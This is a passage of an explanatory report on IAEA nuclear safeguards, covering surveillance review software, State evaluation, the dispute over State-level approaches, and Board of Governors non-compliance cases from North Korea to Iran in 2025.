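To use this last function, the reviewer marks the region of interest in the picture, such as the hatch through which casks leave the hall. The software compares that region in each picture with the same region in the previous one and flags the picture if the difference exceeds a set threshold. It ignores everything outside the region, so a forklift at the other end of the hall does not trigger a flag.

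The method produces many false alarms because it measures how much the picture has changed, not what changed it. Suppose the region contains 10,000 pixels and the software flags any picture in which more than 2 percent of them change noticeably. A cask that covers 3,000 pixels will trigger it, but so will a worker who covers 250 pixels or a lamp going out, which changes nearly all of them. Raising the threshold to 5 percent would stop the worker from triggering it, but the software would also miss a small container that covers 400 pixels. Missing a real removal is much worse than looking at a harmless picture, so reviewers have good reason to keep the threshold low.

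Even at a slow setting of one picture every 10 minutes, a camera takes 144 pictures a day, or 12,960 in 90 days. In the table, an inspector needs 2 seconds per picture to look through the full record and 15 seconds for each flagged picture, because working out what set off the software takes longer. The software flags 5 percent of the pictures. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not IAEA data.

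| Cameras | Pictures in 90 days | Time to view all of them | Flagged pictures | Time to check the flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,960 | 7.2 hours | 648 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 51,840 | 28.8 hours | 2,592 | 10.8 hours |
| 16 | 207,360 | 115 hours | 10,368 | 43 hours |
| 1,400 | 18.1 million | 10,080 hours | 907,200 | 3,780 hours |

The software removes 95 percent of the pictures but reduces the review work by only about 60 percent. If 30 of the 648 flagged pictures showed casks, the other 618, or 95 percent of all flagged pictures, would be false alarms.

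In a busy hall, the software might flag 40 percent of the pictures. Checking those would take 21.6 hours per camera, three times as long as skimming the full record. Optical surveillance therefore works best in storage areas, where little happens. The IAEA's newer image-recognition software is designed to reduce false alarms by identifying objects such as casks.

A shorter interval between pictures means more images to review. At one picture a minute, viewing every image from 1,400 cameras would take about 100,000 hours a quarter. That is more than nine 40-hour weeks for each of the roughly 275 inspectors who regularly worked in the field in 2022.

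The IAEA can also take fewer pictures in the first place, by having the camera record only when the scene changes, a seal opens or a detector registers radiation. This leaves less data to store and transmit, but if the trigger fails, there is no picture to go back to. With a timed camera, an inspector who becomes suspicious can still look at the pictures that the software did not flag. An operator who knew the trigger's threshold could try to stay below it, so the IAEA keeps such settings confidential. Participants in the 2002 workshop also wanted the trigger signals authenticated, in case someone tampered with the threshold.

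GARS became hard to maintain as it aged. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), describes GARS's successor, which plays synchronized pictures from old and new cameras, detects motion better and lets inspectors save a review and continue it later. The developers reported that IAEA inspectors who tested it expected reviews to take significantly less time than with GARS, but they gave no figure.

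### Comparing the records

A flagged picture of a cask means little by itself, so the inspector checks whether the operator declared a transfer and compares the picture with any detector readings and seal records. The Integrated Review and Analysis Package (IRAP), which the IAEA developed with the European Commission, puts data from several sensors on one timeline, so the inspector does not have to match them by hand.

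When spent fuel goes into dry storage, for example, the operator may move it from the pond to a concrete silo. A neutron detector rides on the transport cask to show whether the contents change on the way. At the silo, two gamma detectors sit in a tube at different heights, and a camera overlooks the area. The timeline for one morning might look like this:

- 09:10: the camera shows the cask arriving.
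- 09:25: the camera shows the crane lifting a container.
- 09:40: the upper detector registers a rise in radiation.
- 09:42: the lower detector registers the same rise.

If the operator declared that it loaded one container that morning, the camera and detector records match the declaration. If the lower detector had reacted first, something would have been coming out of the silo. The inspector would know from the detectors alone that radiation had risen but not why, and from the camera alone that a container had been moved but not whether it was empty.

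This works only if the clocks agree. If the camera's clock were 20 minutes fast, the container would seem to go in after the radiation had already risen, and an ordinary transfer would look suspicious. The 2002 workshop discussed this problem and compared a trusted time source with clocks that drift, particularly when part of a system is down for a long time.

In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorized IRAP at more than 20 additional facilities. It is also developing an automated extension, the Near Real Time System, and has built a first prototype for Finland's encapsulation plant and underground repository at Onkalo. The plant will pack spent fuel into canisters for burial, after which the fuel will be extremely hard to measure again. If an inspector found a discrepancy three months later, the canister might already be underground, so the IAEA benefits from finding problems before burial.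 Two facilities in Japan are to get a similar system.

The IAEA attributes the availability of its equipment, which was above 99.9 percent that year, to spare capacity, easily swapped parts, and preventive maintenance. A working camera would presumably still count as available when the lights were out, although its pictures would be useless. The IAEA developed a battery-powered lamp for that situation.

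### What the inspector decides

In most cases the inspector accepts the sequence. For example, the picture shows a cask at 10:40, the operator declared a transfer that morning, and the detector registered fuel passing. The inspector records the period reviewed and the findings in a working paper.

If the operator declared nothing, the inspector has an anomaly and asks for an explanation. The operator might answer that staff were testing the crane with an empty cask, which a flat detector reading would support. The inspector then has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. Software cannot easily make that judgment, because it depends on what a crane test normally looks like at that plant and whether the operator's account fits what else the inspector knows.

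Sometimes the record is unusable. If the lights fail for four hours, for example, the inspector has to judge whether anyone could have moved fuel in that time and whether a second device, such as a seal, covered the gap. If a second device did cover it, the inspector can probably still rely on the earlier measurement. If not, the result is inconclusive and someone has to visit the plant to verify the material again.

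Software already influences these decisions because it selects which pictures the inspector sees. Inspectors never see most of the record unless they also review the unflagged pictures. A reviewer who sets the flagging threshold too high can therefore miss a removal even if they judged every flagged picture correctly.

The IAEA shares some data with national authorities, but only with the approval of the head of the Department of Safeguards. Under a system it introduced in 2009, the operator or national authority has to submit its declaration before the system releases the IAEA's data for that facility. Otherwise, the operator could write its declaration to match the data.

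### Authorization before use

Inspectors may not use a new camera or program routinely until the IAEA has authorized it under a quality assurance procedure. The IAEA defines what it needs, and member States often pay for and develop the product. The IAEA then tests whether the product meets its specifications, keeps working, is easy to transport and, above all, suits inspectors working in a nuclear plant.

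Before installing an unattended monitoring system, technicians run it in Vienna on simulated signals for at least 90 days, the typical gap between visits. A system that broke down after 70 days in the field would leave 20 days without data, so the IAEA wants to catch such failures before installation. Independent specialists look for ways to defeat the seals, and unattended systems go through similar assessments. Participants in the 2002 workshop discussed testing equipment for the equivalent of ten years, but several thought this too long because manufacturers often stopped supporting their products after five to seven years. Participants also worried that cameras and seals sometimes waited for months in the destination country before the IAEA took control of them, giving someone time to tamper with them.

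The IAEA sometimes authorizes equipment only for a specific task or site. After trials with Sweden and Finland, it authorized a robot that photographs the blue glow of spent fuel, but only to detect whether part of the fuel is missing. According to the Sandia overview, the IAEA accepted one radio-linked seal only for a single plutonium store in the United States. It also authorizes review software facility by facility, which makes sense because a program that works well in one storage hall may do badly in another with different lighting or a different crane. The drawback is that useful tools spread slowly.

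### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia, 2022

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site on February 24, 2022, and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on March 4. On March 8 the IAEA announced that it was no longer receiving data from its safeguards equipment at Chornobyl. A day later it reported the same problem at Zaporizhzhia.

The link from Zaporizhzhia came back within days but failed again at the end of May and in late June. The Chornobyl link took longer to restore. Russian troops left at the end of March, and in late April an IAEA team led by Grossi went to the site and began repairing the connection, which was working again by June.

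When a link fails, the IAEA cannot see what is happening at the plant, but the cameras and detectors go on storing data as long as they have power and storage space. Once the connection is back, or an inspector reaches the plant, the IAEA can retrieve the data, check the signatures and review the period it missed. It maintains continuity of knowledge only if the devices kept running and nobody tampered with them.

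Power was a particular concern at Chornobyl, which had no grid power for several days from March 9 and depended on diesel generators. The IAEA's older multi-camera systems were built to run for about 48 hours on their own backup power.

Even with a working link, the IAEA still had to count and measure the fuel at Zaporizhzhia in person from time to time, and Grossi cited this as one reason a visit was urgent. An IAEA team reached the plant on September 1, 2022, carried out safeguards checks and inspected the damage. Some of its members stayed, and the IAEA has kept staff there since.

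The fighting also stopped the transfer of spent fuel from three other Ukrainian plants to the central store at Chornobyl, but transfers have since resumed. The IAEA expected to finish the infrastructure for more unattended equipment, inside the steel arch that covers Chornobyl's destroyed reactor, in 2026. It wants the equipment in place before anyone starts dismantling the old shelter under the arch. Nobody has a reliable inventory of the fuel in the wreckage, so inspectors will have to rely heavily on records of what comes out.

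## From the inspector's finding to the Director General: State evaluation since the 1990s

After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA began to evaluate each State as a whole, and completed its first State evaluation report in 1995. An inspector's finding at one plant is now one item in such an evaluation, and several people examine it before the Director General reports to the Board of Governors. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which the Secretariat wrote to answer questions from member States, gives the fullest account of this process.

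### An unexplained cask

In a variation on the earlier example, the operator explains the undeclared cask as a crane test, but the radiation detector that could have shown the cask was empty had lost power that afternoon. The case is invented, but the steps that follow are the ones the IAEA uses.

The inspector could accept the explanation if another record supported it. None does, so the inspector reports the anomaly as unresolved. IAEA staff then check whether an error of their own caused it. When a sample gives a strange result, for example, they look for a wrong label, a laboratory error or contamination before they follow it up with the State. Here they would check the camera's clock and whether the inspector compared the pictures with the right day's declaration. If they found that such an error explained the anomaly, they would not pursue it further.

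Otherwise the IAEA operations division responsible for the country asks the State by telephone, email or letter, or at a meeting with the national authority. The model safeguards agreement obliges a State to clarify its reports on request. Many questions concern arithmetic mistakes or missing answers on a form. Others are more serious, as when a satellite image shows a building that is not on the State's site map, or a scientific article describes work with nuclear material that the State never reported.

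For the cask, the State might produce the crane's maintenance log. The IAEA could also recount and remeasure the fuel in the pond to check whether any was missing. The State can supply evidence, but IAEA staff decide whether it is good enough.

The State also receives formal statements, named after paragraph 90 of the model agreement. A 90(a) statement gives the results of inspections, and a 90(b) statement gives the IAEA's conclusions from its verification, usually for one accounting area after an inventory. States with an additional protocol receive further statements on the activities under it. The State can therefore see in writing that the cask remains unexplained, and can respond.

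### The State evaluation group

The anomaly also goes to the State evaluation group. The Department of Safeguards has one for every State with a safeguards agreement in force, led by a country officer from the responsible operations division. The other members come from the operations divisions, which employ the inspectors, and from the parts of the Department that analyze State reports, satellite images and other information. An inspector who has walked through the plant can therefore work with an analyst who knows what the country has been importing.

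The group works throughout the year and also plans the inspections. It writes a yearly plan of activities and the State-level safeguards approach, an internal document that sets out what the IAEA needs to detect in that country and how. If the group is still worried about the cask in June, it can add a visit to the plan. This makes follow-up quick, but the group's opinion of a State also affects what evidence the IAEA collects there, so a mistaken opinion could last for years.

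Most of the group's information comes from the State and from the IAEA's own verification. The rest comes from outside sources, including scientific literature, patents, trade data, satellite images and reports from other governments. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchases that a supplier or government had refused.

Much of the work consists of comparing records created for different purposes. If one State reports shipping uranium to another, the receiving State should report its arrival. If two States declare a joint research project, their declarations should agree. The IAEA also has a directory of radiotherapy centers, and some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding. The IAEA can therefore ask why a State whose hospitals have such machines reports no depleted uranium.

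For the cask, the group would compare the camera's pictures with the fuel accounts, the detector's earlier readings and the seals on other casks. It would check environmental samples for particles that a power plant should not produce, and satellite images for an unexplained building where someone could process spent fuel. It would also search for published research on dissolving fuel and attempts to buy remote-handling equipment.

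If none of this turned up anything unusual, an undeclared crane movement would be weak evidence of diversion, but it would matter much more if a sample contained separated plutonium and a supplier had recently refused to sell the State remote-handling equipment. The inspector at the pond cannot make this assessment alone, because most of the relevant evidence comes from elsewhere.

Analysts check each source before the group uses it. For a scientific article, they consider the reputation of the journal, whether the results make technical sense and whether the experiment used nuclear material. The IAEA said in 2025 that software now collects some open-source material automatically, but that an analyst still has to validate each item.

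Intelligence from other governments needs particular care because a government may have its own reasons for accusing a rival. The IAEA wrote that some third-party information had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility, and that it always approached the State in question first. This is fair only if the State learns enough about the allegation to answer it. A government that supplies intelligence may not let the IAEA show the State the original documents, which makes a false allegation hard to disprove.

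The IAEA has much less information about a State that has little or no nuclear material. Inspections there are rare, so the State evaluation group relies more on open sources and on what other countries report exporting to that State.

The IAEA trains the groups in collaborative analysis and gives them structured methods to limit individual bias. This seems sensible, but the IAEA has not published a test of how well it works, such as having two groups evaluate the same State independently.

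### From the evaluation report to the Board

The group writes up its analysis in a State evaluation report and recommends a conclusion. The operations division reviews the report, and its director must approve it. This is a human checkpoint, a step where a named person or body must examine the evidence before the process continues. A director who thought the group had accepted the crane story too easily could withhold approval until it had done more work.

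A departmental committee and its subcommittee then review the report. A separate section in the office of the Deputy Director General, who heads the Department, checks the report's quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General and can disagree with the group, though the IAEA does not publish how often it does.

The Deputy Director General, Massimo Aparo, is responsible for the whole process. He must approve each State-level approach, so he also helps decide what inspectors look for. The Director General can accept the committee's recommendations or ask for more work. He reports the Secretariat's findings and conclusions for all States in the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, but he does not have to wait for it if something is urgent. The Board considers the report, takes note of it and authorizes publication of a shorter Safeguards Statement.

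The cask anomaly could reach the Director General in several ways. If inspectors remeasured the fuel and found all of it, the evaluation report would record the anomaly as resolved, and the State would get its usual conclusion. If fuel were missing and the State could not explain why, the Director General would have to inform the Board.

The judgment is difficult when the pond is too crowded to measure everything and the crane log looks plausible but proves little. Before the IAEA draws a conclusion, its staff must have "addressed" all anomalies and assessed whether any of them amounts to a safeguards concern, but they need not be certain about every past event. The group, the division director and the committee all have to judge whether the follow-up has been sufficient, and they could reasonably disagree.

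The evidence gets shorter at each step. An inspector may have looked at hundreds of pictures, while the group may need only a page about the cask and the committee a paragraph. The public sees one sentence about the State. Senior staff can catch weak reasoning in these summaries, but they are unlikely to notice a picture that the inspector missed or that the review software never flagged. The group might still find other signs of the same diversion, so it has good reason to use sources that do not depend on the camera.

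### The kinds of conclusion

The conclusion the IAEA can draw depends on the State's safeguards agreement and on how far the evaluation has progressed. The table combines the requirements on the IAEA's website with the 2025 totals from Sada Elbalad.

| Agreement | What the Secretariat must establish | Conclusion | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | No indication of diversion, of undeclared production or processing at declared locations, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
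| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | No indication of diversion, or of undeclared production or processing at declared locations | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | No indication of diversion, or of undeclared production or processing at declared locations | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
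| Agreement covering only specified items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | No indication of diversion of the material or misuse of the items under safeguards | The material and items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary offer by one of the five nuclear-weapon States | No indication that the State withdrew material without declaring it | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |

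The table adds up to 178 States, while the IAEA counts 179 for which it drew a conclusion. The missing State appears to be Iran, for which the IAEA could draw a conclusion on only part of the declared material.

The IAEA calls the conclusion for the 75 States the "broader conclusion". It is the only conclusion that covers material a State may have hidden. The IAEA first drew it in 1999 and draws it only for States with an additional protocol in force. The conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan are much narrower and do not cover the nuclear material that all three have outside safeguards.

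Each conclusion starts from the fact that the Secretariat found no indication of a problem. How much this means depends on how likely the Secretariat was to find one. Let q be the chance, before anyone looks, that a State is diverting material, and d the chance that the IAEA would detect it. If the IAEA finds nothing, and assuming that it never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

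If q is 1 in 100 and d is 20 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 1 in 125. If d is 90 percent, the chance falls to about 1 in 990. The IAEA does not calculate q for any State, and doing so would be highly contentious politically. It does set detection probabilities of 90, 50 or 20 percent for its checks on declared material, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection.

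The IAEA has no such figures for undeclared material in a State as a whole. In 2014 it said it would specify the level of activity for this purpose "in more general terms". So the broader conclusion, though the strongest claim, depends most on judgment. This is hard to avoid because nobody can calculate the chance of finding a secret plant without knowing what kind of plant it is or where it might be.

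The IAEA therefore draws a conclusion only after it has carried out enough safeguards activities, evaluated all the relevant information and followed up the anomalies. It does not treat an absence of findings as reassurance.

The IAEA can decline to draw a conclusion about a State without accusing it of anything. Three non-nuclear-weapon States in the NPT had no safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2025, so the IAEA had no basis for a conclusion about them. For the 11 States with the old small quantities protocol, the IAEA says it is "no longer able" to draw conclusions, partly because so much time has passed since the Board revised the protocol in 2005. It evidently used to accept weaker evidence from them. Most of these States probably have very little nuclear material, so the lack of a conclusion about them is much less worrying than the lack of one about Iran's highly enriched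 uranium.

A State can fail to receive the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong, as happened with Ukraine. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside the country's control kept the agency from verifying certain declared material. The agency found no indication that would give rise to a proliferation concern, and it still drew a more limited conclusion.

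The broader conclusion also affects how much inspection a State gets. Once the IAEA has drawn it, the agency can move to integrated safeguards, which combine the measures in both agreements and usually need fewer routine inspections. In 2014 the 53 States under integrated safeguards had 75 percent of all safeguarded material and took about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 States with only a comprehensive agreement had 2 percent of the material and took more than 20 percent of the budget. Safeguards therefore cost at least 15 times as much per unit of material in those 55 States as in the 53 under integrated safeguards.

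The comparison exaggerates the saving, because even a small stock needs a visit and Iran alone took a good deal of the IAEA's effort. Still, States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion. The IAEA takes a risk in drawing that conclusion, because fewer inspections make a wrong conclusion harder to discover. Unannounced and randomly timed inspections reduce this risk, and the group evaluates the State again every year.

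### Checking the evaluators

Every year the Deputy Director General appoints temporary teams from within the Department to review the evaluations of selected States. These teams add a second opinion to the committee's routine review, although they are reviewing their colleagues' work. Outside reviewers would be more independent, but they would need confidential information about the State, which governments are unlikely to let them see.

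The Department also checks whether inspectors did what the yearly plan required and whether the work met its objectives. Inspectors can complete the plan and still miss an objective, for example if a camera failure leaves the fuel unverified. If the work falls short, the IAEA may plan more.

Quality audits are a limited check on judgment. In the year to June 2025 the Department carried out two internal quality audits and one assessment. They looked mainly at how it manages knowledge, and the audits checked whether two laboratories met international standards. Checking laboratories is useful when an evaluation depends on their results, but it does not show whether the evaluation group drew the right conclusion from those results. Auditors from outside the Department also examine its procedures from time to time.

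The biggest recent change is in how groups decide what to look for. They use acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible ways a State could obtain material for a weapon, without assuming anything about its intentions. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a State that has only a reactor. It could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium in a secret plant, so the IAEA would look for signs of such a plant, for instance by taking environmental samples at research institutes.

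Two groups could still disagree about how quickly a State could build a secret plant, and therefore how many inspections the State needed. The Department standardized these estimates in a project that ran from 2019 to 2023. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material and a list of the equipment and skills a State would need.

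Each group now estimates whether each path would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Short paths and paths that use highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium, enrichment or reprocessing get more attention. The Department sets a goal for how well the IAEA should cover each path and performance targets for detecting the steps along it. The group then chooses inspections and other measures to meet the targets.

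For example, suppose the IAEA had a 50 percent chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel and a 30 percent chance of detecting the secret plant. If the two chances were independent, it would have a 65 percent chance of detecting at least one step:

1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65

A group that wanted an 80 percent chance of detection overall could improve the checks at the pond until they were about 71 percent likely to detect the removal, or it could look harder for the secret plant. These percentages are invented, and the method's main difficulty is estimating real ones, especially for the plant.

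The Department finalized the new procedure in 2024. By June 2025 it had used the procedure to write or update the safeguards approaches for 45 States, all with the broader conclusion. The IAEA reported that the results were consistent and reproducible. Although this is its assessment of its own work, written standards at least let a reviewer see where a group departed from them. The group still has much to judge, including whether the crane crew was telling the truth about the cask.

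### The dispute over the State-level concept

Planning safeguards around a whole country, which the IAEA calls the State-level concept, made some governments uneasy. The IAEA put the first approach for an individual State into effect in 2001, for a State that already had the broader conclusion, and introduced the term to the Board in its implementation report for 2004. By 2013, 53 States had their own approaches, and the Secretariat planned to develop them for every State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

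Russia and several other member States objected. The uniform checklist of the Safeguards Criteria let governments see whether the IAEA treated them alike, which would be much harder if inspections depended on the Secretariat's view of the whole country. The critics feared that staff would treat States unequally, be swayed by political opinions or hostile intelligence, and take on powers that the Board had not approved. In September 2012 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, asked for a report.

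The Secretariat's first answer, in August 2013, was 11 pages long. It argued that it had to consider the whole State because comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material there, including material the State has not declared. The old checklist assumed that any State might have everything it needed to make a nuclear explosive device, so it took little account of whether a country could actually process diverted material. The Secretariat said it would instead consider six factors:

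- the State's agreements and the IAEA's current conclusion about it
- its nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its national or regional nuclear accounting authority
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections
- the State's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there

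The IAEA wrote that these factors "are not used to rate or grade States" and that they leave out political considerations. Many Board members still had questions when they discussed the report in September 2013. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member States between January and July 2014 and then issued the much longer document that describes the evaluation groups and review committees.

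The second answer set firmer limits. It made the six factors an exhaustive list, so a group may not add another because it distrusts a government. The IAEA promised to consult States about the factors, especially those that might affect inspections in the field, and said that the new approach gave it no additional rights and required no additional information from States.

This answered the legal objection fairly well, because the IAEA can still do only what a State's agreements allow, whatever the evaluation group thinks of the State. It also answered part of the objection about subjectivity, because the IAEA gave examples of relevant experience that a State can check for itself, such as frequent power cuts that affect equipment or delays in shipping samples.

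Cooperation is harder to assess. A late reply to the IAEA's question about the cask might mean that the State was hiding something, or that its nuclear authority had too few staff to answer sooner. Uniform procedures can require a group to give reasons for its interpretation, but the group still has to use judgment. The State can discuss the relevant parts of its safeguards approach with the IAEA, but the full document is internal to the IAEA, so the State cannot see how much weight its late reply received.

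In 2024 the General Conference welcomed the clarifications. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that it supported the concept as a way to make safeguards more efficient and effective, and looked forward to more information as the work continued.

Russia still objects to State-level approaches. In a statement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Russian Mission to the UN called them "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States". Russia wants the Secretariat to submit a comprehensive report for the Board to consider and decide on. The Mission also warned against politicized safeguards and departures from the presumption of innocence.

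Russia has a point about procedure, because in both 2013 and 2014 the Secretariat asked the Board only to take note of its report, not to approve the concept. But "experiment" is an odd word for a practice that began in 2001, and Russian experts helped standardize the path analysis. The presumption of innocence is a reasonable standard for the Board when it considers whether a State has broken its agreement. It suits inspectors less well, because an inspector who had to presume that the crane story was true would have no reason to check it.

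The new procedure gives some evidence on whether the concept leads to unequal treatment. For almost all the States where the IAEA has applied it, the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell, and a few States needed a limited increase. But the IAEA had already found no sign of undeclared activity in these States. In mid-2025 the IAEA was still adapting the procedure for States without the broader conclusion, including those without an additional protocol, where a group's judgment is more likely to lead to closer inspection.

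## What the Board of Governors decides: cases from 1991 to 2026

The Director General can report that a State has failed to explain something, but only the Board of Governors can find the State in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Since 1991 the Board has made this finding about six States: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Board also decides when to report a case to the United Nations Security Council.

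### Two legal routes

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the State to remedy it at once, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the State does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. These penalties hardly affect a State that no longer needs the IAEA's help. The Security Council has much stronger powers, including imposing sanctions that bind every UN member.

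Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA cannot confirm that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. It does not have to show that the State diverted material or broke a rule. The Board may report to the Security Council but is not required to, and it must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the State every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

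If the IAEA could prove that the operator in the earlier example had lied about the crane, the Board could use Article XII.C. If the State locked the inspectors out of the pond so that nobody could count the fuel, the Board could also use paragraph 19. In principle, a State could fall under paragraph 19 through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material for 2025 because of the war. The Board has not used the paragraph against Ukraine, and the word "may" in the paragraph makes its use optional.

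Neither text defines how serious a breach has to be, and there is no minimum quantity of material or number of late answers. The Board decides by a majority of the members voting, not counting abstentions, and no member has a veto.

### North Korea, 1993

The Board's first finding, against Iraq in July 1991, was relatively easy, because inspectors had already uncovered the program and Iraq had admitted much of it. In North Korea the IAEA had to infer what had happened from traces.

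North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in March 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories worked out how old the plutonium was. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is approximately

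2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 0.05 one year after separation, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three, so plutonium from a single separation should have a single age. The North Korean samples had several ages, and the IAEA concluded that the country had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991.

The laboratories could show that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared waste. It knew about them largely from American satellite images, which US officials showed to the Board in a closed session in February 1993. Hans Blix, then Director General, asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

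On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. It also found that the Agency could not verify non-diversion, so it used both routes. It immediately reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the treaty but imposed no sanctions.

### South Korea, 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out nuclear experiments without declaring them. It was preparing its first declarations under an additional protocol that had recently entered into force. In 1982 scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and in 2000 others had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. Inspectors visited the laboratories, took samples and largely confirmed the account.

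These were breaches, and in another country the enrichment level alone would have alarmed the Board. But the plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, South Korea cooperated, and the IAEA found no sign that the experiments had continued. In November the Board's chair said in summing up that members shared the Director General's serious concern. The Board did not vote, made no finding of non-compliance and reported nothing to the Security Council.

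The Board could have treated South Korea as it had treated Libya eight months earlier. Libya had just given up a secret weapons program, and the Board found it in non-compliance but praised its cooperation and reported the matter to the Council for information only. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards at the time of the South Korean case, later criticized the Board for not making a formal finding there. His criticism is persuasive. If a small breach by a cooperative State does not count as non-compliance, the Board has to decide case by case how small the breach must be and how cooperative the State, and other States will notice who the State's allies are.

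### Iran, 2005–2006

In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed enrichment, uranium conversion and plutonium separation work for about 18 years. The evidence included environmental samples, inspection findings and Iran's own admissions. The Board deplored the breaches but did not call them non-compliance, because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and sign an additional protocol.

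The Board made its finding in September 2005, a few weeks after Iran resumed uranium conversion. It based the finding on the breaches described in the 2003 report, so the main evidence was almost two years old. Iran's behavior and the state of the negotiations had changed since then. The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and the Board postponed the report to the Security Council.

Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006. On February 4 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favor. The Council then ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

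### Syria, 2011 and 2026

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zour in eastern Syria, and the Syrian government leveled what was left. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria could not credibly explain. Syria then refused further access. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, based on the samples, satellite images and information from other governments.

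The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June and immediately reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 35 members voted in favor. Russia and China opposed the resolution, arguing that a destroyed building posed no threat, and the Council took no action.

Later evidence showed that the IAEA had been right about the building. Inspectors sampled three related locations in 2024 and found many uranium particles at one, some of them consistent with converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide, Arms Control Today (2025) reported. After Bashar al-Assad fell from power that December, the new government let the IAEA visit the former nuclear sites, where inspectors saw the buried remains of the reactor and 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. The Board unanimously ended the case on September 9,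 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). Syria is still bound by its safeguards agreement, and Director General Grossi must keep reporting on the excavation.

The Syrian case is unusual because excavation later made it possible to check the Secretariat's judgment. The Board acted on a conclusion of "very likely", which 17 members were willing to accept. Waiting for certainty would have delayed the decision by 15 years.

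### The finding against Iran, June 12, 2025

The Board's second finding against Iran followed another long investigation. In June 2020 the Board passed a resolution, by 25 votes to 2 with 7 abstentions, asking Iran to cooperate, and it repeated the request in four more resolutions by the end of 2024. Inspectors had found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin" (processed by people) at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites.

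In a report of May 31, 2025, the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities at three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. He judged that the locations had been part of a secret, organized program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then removed it. The IAEA did not know where it went, and Iran's explanations were not technically credible.

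The Board took these conclusions into its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and drew three legal consequences:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material, the finding that paragraph 19 describes. Iran's own agreement has the same wording in its Article 19.
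- Because the Director General could not give assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful, there were questions for the Security Council.

The evidence consisted of swipe samples, laboratory results and years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, which IAEA staff had to interpret. The Board cited no camera or seal records. Cameras could hardly have helped, because the IAEA had never installed any at Turquzabad or Varamin. The resolution also mentioned Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but only as background to the finding.

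The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to diplomats quoted by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two members did not vote.

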